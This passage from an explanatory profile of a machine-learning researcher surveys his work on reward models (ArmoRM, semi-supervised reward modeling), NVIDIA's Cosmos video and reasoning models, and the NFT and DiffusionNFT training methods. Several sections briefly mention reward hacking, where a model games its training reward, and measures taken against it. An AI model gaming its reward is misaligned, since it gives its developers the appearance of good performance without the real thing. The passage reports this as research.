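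*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (October 2024), a harder comparison, measured how well reward models separate correct from incorrect answers on five benchmarks. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ArmoRM averaged 0.60. It reached 0.66 on math but only 0.54 on programming, despite scoring 97.3% on RewardBench's reasoning section. Its rivals also scored low. On answers from four language models, ArmoRM and an earlier version of the Skywork model each averaged about 0.61.

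Researchers have also asked how much gating weights explain. A quality's weight shows how much it could affect the choice between two answers, which may differ from how much it did. Suppose safety has a weight of 0.6 and helpfulness 0.3. If both answers score 0.9 on safety, safety doesn't affect the choice. If they score 0.8 and 0.5 on helpfulness, helpfulness adds 0.09 to the difference between their overall scores and may decide the result despite its smaller weight.

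Yifan Wang (Saarland University), Mu and colleagues tested this distinction in *Beyond Routing Weights* (2026). They trained reward models with a gating network and 20 scoring heads, called experts, and looked for the examples that best show what each expert does. When they picked examples by gating weight, the expert and the full model preferred the same answer about 78% of the time. When they instead used the weight multiplied by the difference between the expert's scores for the two answers, agreement rose to 93%.

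Those experts had no assigned meaning, whereas each of ArmoRM's scores has a name and a rating scale, so the finding doesn't show that ArmoRM's scores are mislabeled. It does support reading the weights together with the score differences, which ArmoRM's design allows.

In an earlier paper, *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), the Saarland group found that gating networks of this general type often give every expert almost the same weight unless training rewards them for being selective. ArmoRM's gating network was trained without such a reward, but neither Saarland paper measures the weights it assigns.

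*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examined the inside of ArmoRM by comparing two ways of finding the parts of the network that matter to its score. One adds up what each part contributes to the score, and the other swaps a part's activity between a good and a bad answer to see how much the score changes. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.03. This suggests that a breakdown of the score may not show what causes it, but the evidence is thin because the average covers only three pairs of answers. Nadaf also used the plain average of the 19 outputs, so the result doesn't apply to the gating network.

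Newer work supports the idea of separate scores. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that detailed ratings reduce reward hacking when prompts differ from the training data. They also found that multi-objective models often score responses poorly because high-quality ratings are scarce. They therefore trained a Bradley-Terry model and a multi-objective model together on shared features, and their 7B model outperformed a 70B baseline. ArmoRM also combines the two kinds of training, but does them one after the other, with frozen features.

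### Semi-supervised reward modeling

Ratings and comparisons are expensive, so in September 2024 Wang returned to self-training, the subject of his work on gradually changing data, to reduce the number needed. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the team first trained a pairwise preference model on a small set of labeled pairs. They then ran several rounds of self-training on the remaining pairs, keeping only pseudo-labels the model gave a probability of at least 80%.

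Their main experiment used Llama-3 8B and about 700,000 pairs, one-sixteenth of which kept their labels. After training on the labeled pairs alone, the model averaged 68.83 on RewardBench's four main sections. Its average rose to 78.98, 82.78 and 84.19 over three rounds of self-training. Training with all the labels gave 86.21, so self-training closed 88% of the gap between using one-sixteenth of the labels and using all of them.

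The choice of one-sixteenth matters because Wang and his colleagues report that self-training improved Llama-3 8B little when it started with a larger share of the labels, such as a quarter. The unlabeled pairs also came from the same datasets as the labeled ones, which makes self-training easier. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method would work on unfamiliar subjects, which the paper gives as a reason for needing it.

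Smaller models gained less evenly. Gemma-2B, which started with a quarter of the labels, rose from 52.44 to 62.54, compared with 65.76 for full labeling. But it stayed at about 36% on Chat Hard, worse than guessing. Wang and his colleagues attribute this to conflicting length biases, since the better answers tend to be longer in the Chat section and simpler in Chat Hard. If so, a model that learns from one kind of example to favor length will confidently mislabel the other kind.

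Unlike the ArmoRM paper, this paper tests whether a better reward model leads to a better language model. The researchers labeled data for DPO with a Gemma-2B reward model from before and after self-training, then trained a language model on each set. The language model trained on the later labels scored 2.29 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 1.76 for the other. Both scores are very low, so this is only a first indication that gains in the reward model carry over to the language model.

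### Views on alignment

In the paper on Directional Preference Alignment, Wang and his co-authors argue that a single reward score pushes a model toward the preference of an "average user". They consider this unfair to underrepresented groups and want users to state their own priorities. They also acknowledge that, with their approach, the language model may learn to produce harmful content if the reward model fails to recognize it.

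In the ArmoRM paper, Wang and colleagues argue that people should be able to check whether a reward model reaches its decisions as humans would, and that such checks would make the language models trained on it more reliable. They imagine a reward model whose high score for an answer is 40% due to helpfulness and 60% due to length. Someone who could see this breakdown would notice the verbosity bias and could change the weights.

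ArmoRM serves the second aim better than the first. Its weights depend on the prompt and not on the user, so everyone who asks the same question gets the same ranking of answers unless someone changes the weights by hand. Its largest source of ratings was GPT-4, through UltraFeedback, so a person who inspects its scores often sees a prediction of how GPT-4 would rate the answer, which may differ from what people want.

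## Work at NVIDIA and Luma AI, 2024 to 2026

At NVIDIA, Wang moved from scoring chatbot answers to working on models that generate video, reason about it or solve math problems. Much of his work there was on Cosmos, the company's open models for robots and self-driving cars. He also co-wrote two papers on training models with their bad outputs as well as their good ones. Ming-Yu Liu, his manager, co-wrote both.

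### The Cosmos video models

Training a robot by trial and error can damage the robot and its surroundings. The robot can practice more safely in a world model, which takes video of what has happened so far, plus an action or a text description, and generates video of what might happen next. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) introduced a set of these models, which NVIDIA trained on about 100 million clips from 20 million hours of video.

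NVIDIA built both diffusion and autoregressive models. The diffusion models start with random noise and gradually remove it until a video remains. The autoregressive models work like language models. A tokenizer converts the video into a sequence of tokens, each one of 64,000 possible codes, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. A clip of about 34 frames takes 12,800 tokens.

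In his CV, Wang describes himself as a leading contributor to the autoregressive models. The paper's contributor list supports this, since his name comes first for their pre-training. He is also listed for work on the tokenizer and on a tool that expands short prompts into detailed ones.

The autoregressive models have between 4 and 13 billion parameters. The smallest can generate low-resolution video in real time, at 10 frames per second on eight H100 GPUs. The tokenizer compresses video so heavily that the results look blurry, so NVIDIA trained a diffusion model to sharpen them. Objects sometimes rose into view from below for no reason. In a test with 100 inputs, the smallest model failed 15% of the time when it started from a single image, and the two largest failed 2% and 3% of the time. With nine starting frames, no model failed more than 2% of the time.

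NVIDIA concluded that its diffusion models produced better video, but that autoregressive models could benefit more from advances in language models. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), which lists Wang as a contributor, introduced a later generation of models trained with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. *Cosmos 3*, which came out in June 2026 after Wang had left NVIDIA, combines the two approaches in one model, with an autoregressive part for reasoning and a diffusion part for generation.

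Wang also co-wrote *InfoTok* (2025), a paper on a video tokenizer that uses more tokens for videos that contain more information. The paper was accepted for an oral presentation at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference.

### Cosmos-Reason1

*Cosmos-Reason1* (2025) introduced two models, with 7 billion and 56 billion parameters, that answer questions about videos, such as whether a robot has finished its task or what a car will do next. Both write out their reasoning before giving an answer in text.

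Training had two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the models imitated about 3.7 million examples. Much of the reasoning in these examples came from DeepSeek-R1, a language model that worked from written descriptions because it can't process video. The second was reinforcement learning on 30,304 multiple-choice questions.

This stage used two programmed rules instead of a learned reward model. One checked whether the model had picked the correct option, and the other rewarded it for marking its reasoning and its answer in the required format. Unlike a reward model such as ArmoRM, the answer check can't favor long answers, but it ignores the quality of the reasoning and only works for questions with an answer key. To prevent reward hacking, NVIDIA balanced how often each option was correct and shuffled the options during training. Some questions needed no human labels. For example,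 the team could reverse a clip and ask whether it was playing forward or backward.

The training algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several answers to each question, nine in this case, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0 and one answer in five is right, each right answer has an advantage of 2 and each wrong one −0.5, so a rare success has a large effect.

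The table shows the 7B model's accuracy in percent at each stage. NVIDIA reported reinforcement learning results only for this size.

| Test | Starting model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense, robotics and driving (average of seven tests) | 50.3 | 60.7 | 65.7 |
| – Robot arm's next action | 38.0 | 58.8 | 73.5 |
| – Driving | 36.0 | 55.6 | 67.0 |
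| – Person's next step in a task | 50.0 | 63.0 | 60.0 |
| – RoboFail (difficult robot scenes) | 57.6 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Intuitive physics (average of three tests) | 42.1 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| – Forward or backward playback | 50.2 | 56.0 | 64.5 |

Reinforcement learning added 5 points to the first average and 7 to the second, less than the earlier fine-tuning had added. Results on individual tests are less certain, since most have only about 100 questions. The gains may depend on training on similar questions. The score on RoboFail rose by only two points, which NVIDIA attributes mainly to a lack of similar training data.

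Wang lists himself on his CV as a core contributor to both stages. The paper credits him with the fine-tuning and with infrastructure for both stages, but not with training the reinforcement learning models. He also lists himself as a core contributor to the successor, Cosmos-Reason2.

### Negative-aware Fine-Tuning

Math problems also have answers that a program can check. Rejection sampling fine-tuning trains a model only on the correct solutions. In *NFT*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) proposed Negative-aware Fine-Tuning, which trains on the wrong ones too. Wang is the last author, and Jun Zhu of Tsinghua University is the corresponding author.

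The method starts from a fact about probabilities. A policy is the set of probabilities with which a model gives each possible answer. Call the model's current probabilities the old policy, and let r be its success rate on a question. The positive policy describes only its correct solutions and the negative policy only its wrong ones. The old policy is then a weighted mixture:

old policy = r × positive policy + (1 − r) × negative policy.

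Solving for the negative policy gives

negative policy = (old policy − r × positive policy) / (1 − r).

Suppose a model begins 40% of its solutions to a problem with a certain step, and half of all its solutions are correct. If only 10% of the correct solutions begin with that step, then out of 100 solutions, 5 correct ones and 35 wrong ones do. The negative policy gives the step a probability of (0.4 − 0.5 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.7, which is the share of wrong solutions that begin with it.

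Training aims to turn the model into the positive policy, so NFT replaces the positive policy's probabilities in the second equation with the model's own. The result is called an implicit negative policy because no separate network computes it. NFT then trains the model to make correct solutions likely under its own policy and wrong solutions likely under the implicit negative one. The second goal pushes the model away from mistakes. In the example, if the model's probability for the step falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the implicit negative probability rises from 0.7 to 0.75.

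Chen and colleagues proved that training on wrong solutions alone would lead to exactly the positive policy, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. Under the same ideal conditions, imitating only correct solutions leads to the same policy, so the theorem shows that a model can learn from wrong solutions but not that this works better than imitating correct ones.

The practical version only approximates the theory, because it applies the formula to each token separately but uses the success rate for the whole question. It skips questions that the model always or never solves and gives harder ones more weight. It also limits the penalty for mistakes, because very strong penalties made the results worse.

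### How NFT relates to GRPO

Chen and colleagues proved that NFT, which imitates examples, can make the same updates as GRPO, which maximizes a reward. This requires weighting the questions in a particular way and using solutions generated by the current model. Under these conditions, if one solution in five is correct, both methods give correct solutions a weight of 2 and wrong ones a weight of −0.5.

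The two methods differ once the model starts to change. GRPO ignores a token once its probability has moved far enough in the desired direction, while NFT gradually reduces the token's influence. In the experiments, the model took 16 training steps on each batch of solutions, so the methods could match exactly only on the first step. The main experiments also used a slightly different weighting, which matches a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO.

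The researchers trained two Qwen models on math questions with whole-number answers. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on six math benchmarks. DAPO is an improved version of GRPO.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| DPO variant, repeated in rounds | 48.9 | – |
| GRPO | 49.5 | – |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
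| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |

NFT and DAPO are practically tied, which supports the paper's main claim that reinforcement learning did better than imitation largely because it used wrong answers. NFT scored 3.4 points higher than rejection sampling fine-tuning on the smaller model and 6.4 points higher on the larger. Some of that gap may come from NFT's extra weight on hard questions, which rejection sampling fine-tuning didn't have in this comparison. Chen and colleagues suggest that wrong answers help the model keep exploring, since its outputs became more varied under NFT and less varied under rejection sampling fine-tuning. Still, correct answers alone accounted for about 80% of the larger model's improvement.

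### DiffusionNFT

NFT also works with rewards between 0 and 1. An answer with a reward of 0.8 counts as 80% positive and 20% negative. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this weighting to train image generators. Wang is the fourth author of the paper, which was another oral presentation at ICLR 2026.

Language models compute a probability for every token, but diffusion models can't easily compute the probability of an image. An earlier method, FlowGRPO, solved this by treating the removal of noise as a series of random steps, each with a known probability. DiffusionNFT avoids probabilities by adding noise to a finished image and training the network to predict the velocity, the direction from the image to the noise. Diffusion models of this type are already trained this way, and DiffusionNFT adds only the reward.

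The network's prediction again has an implicit negative counterpart, which in the simplest setting lies equally far from the old network's prediction on the opposite side. If the old network predicts 3 for some value and the new one predicts 4, the negative prediction is 2. For an image with a reward of 0.8, training weights the error of the 4 by 0.8 and the error of the 2 by 0.2. Training therefore moves the network toward images with high rewards and away from those with low rewards.

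Zheng and colleagues tested DiffusionNFT on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. On GenEval, which checks whether an image contains what the prompt describes, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 steps. FlowGRPO reached 0.95 after more than 5,000 steps. Across four tasks, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than FlowGRPO.

The gain looks larger than it would be for most users because the researchers measured the starting score of 0.24 without classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that makes images follow the prompt more closely. With guidance, the original model scored 0.63. GenEval was also the training reward, so the 0.98 shows how well the method maximizes a given score rather than how good the images are in general.

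A second experiment addressed this by training one model on five rewards together, including learned models of human preference. The model's scores also rose on three measures it hadn't trained on, and its GenEval score still reached 0.94. Those three measures are automatic too, so the result doesn't show that people prefer the images.

Without negative examples, rewards collapsed almost immediately, whereas language models learning mathematics still learn well from correct answers alone. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) has since adapted the method to generators that predict an average velocity.

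### Luma AI and Uni-1

Uni-1, the model Wang worked on at Luma AI, creates and edits images from text and up to nine reference images. According to Luma AI, it is an autoregressive transformer that handles text and images in a single sequence and can reason about a request before and during image generation. Wang had worked on autoregressive video models at NVIDIA, but Luma doesn't say who designed which part of Uni-1.

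Luma reports that learning to generate images made Uni-1 better at understanding them, particularly at locating objects. It also reports a record score on RISEBench, which tests image edits that require reasoning, such as showing how a scene changes over time. VentureBeat reported in *Luma AI launches Uni-1, a model that outscores Google and OpenAI* that the model costs 10 to 30% less than its rivals at high resolution.

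Luma has published very little about how it trained Uni-1. Its technical report doesn't cover the training data, the post-training, or whether Luma used a reward model, so it's unclear whether Uni-1 uses any methods from Wang's earlier papers.

Luma's human-preference results are also hard to assess because Luma doesn't say who made the choices or how many there were. The results use Elo ratings, which, like the Bradley-Terry model, turn pairwise choices into scores. Luma ranks Uni-1 first overall, for style and editing, and for generation from reference images. It ranks second for generating images from text alone, behind Google's Nano Banana, according to The Decoder's *Luma AI's Uni-1 could be the first real challenger to Google's Nano* (2026). Wang's page mentions the first place but not the second.

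Luma has since offered developers a version called Uni-1.1, but has not named the people who worked on it. The latest news on Wang's personal page is the release of Uni-1 in March 2026.
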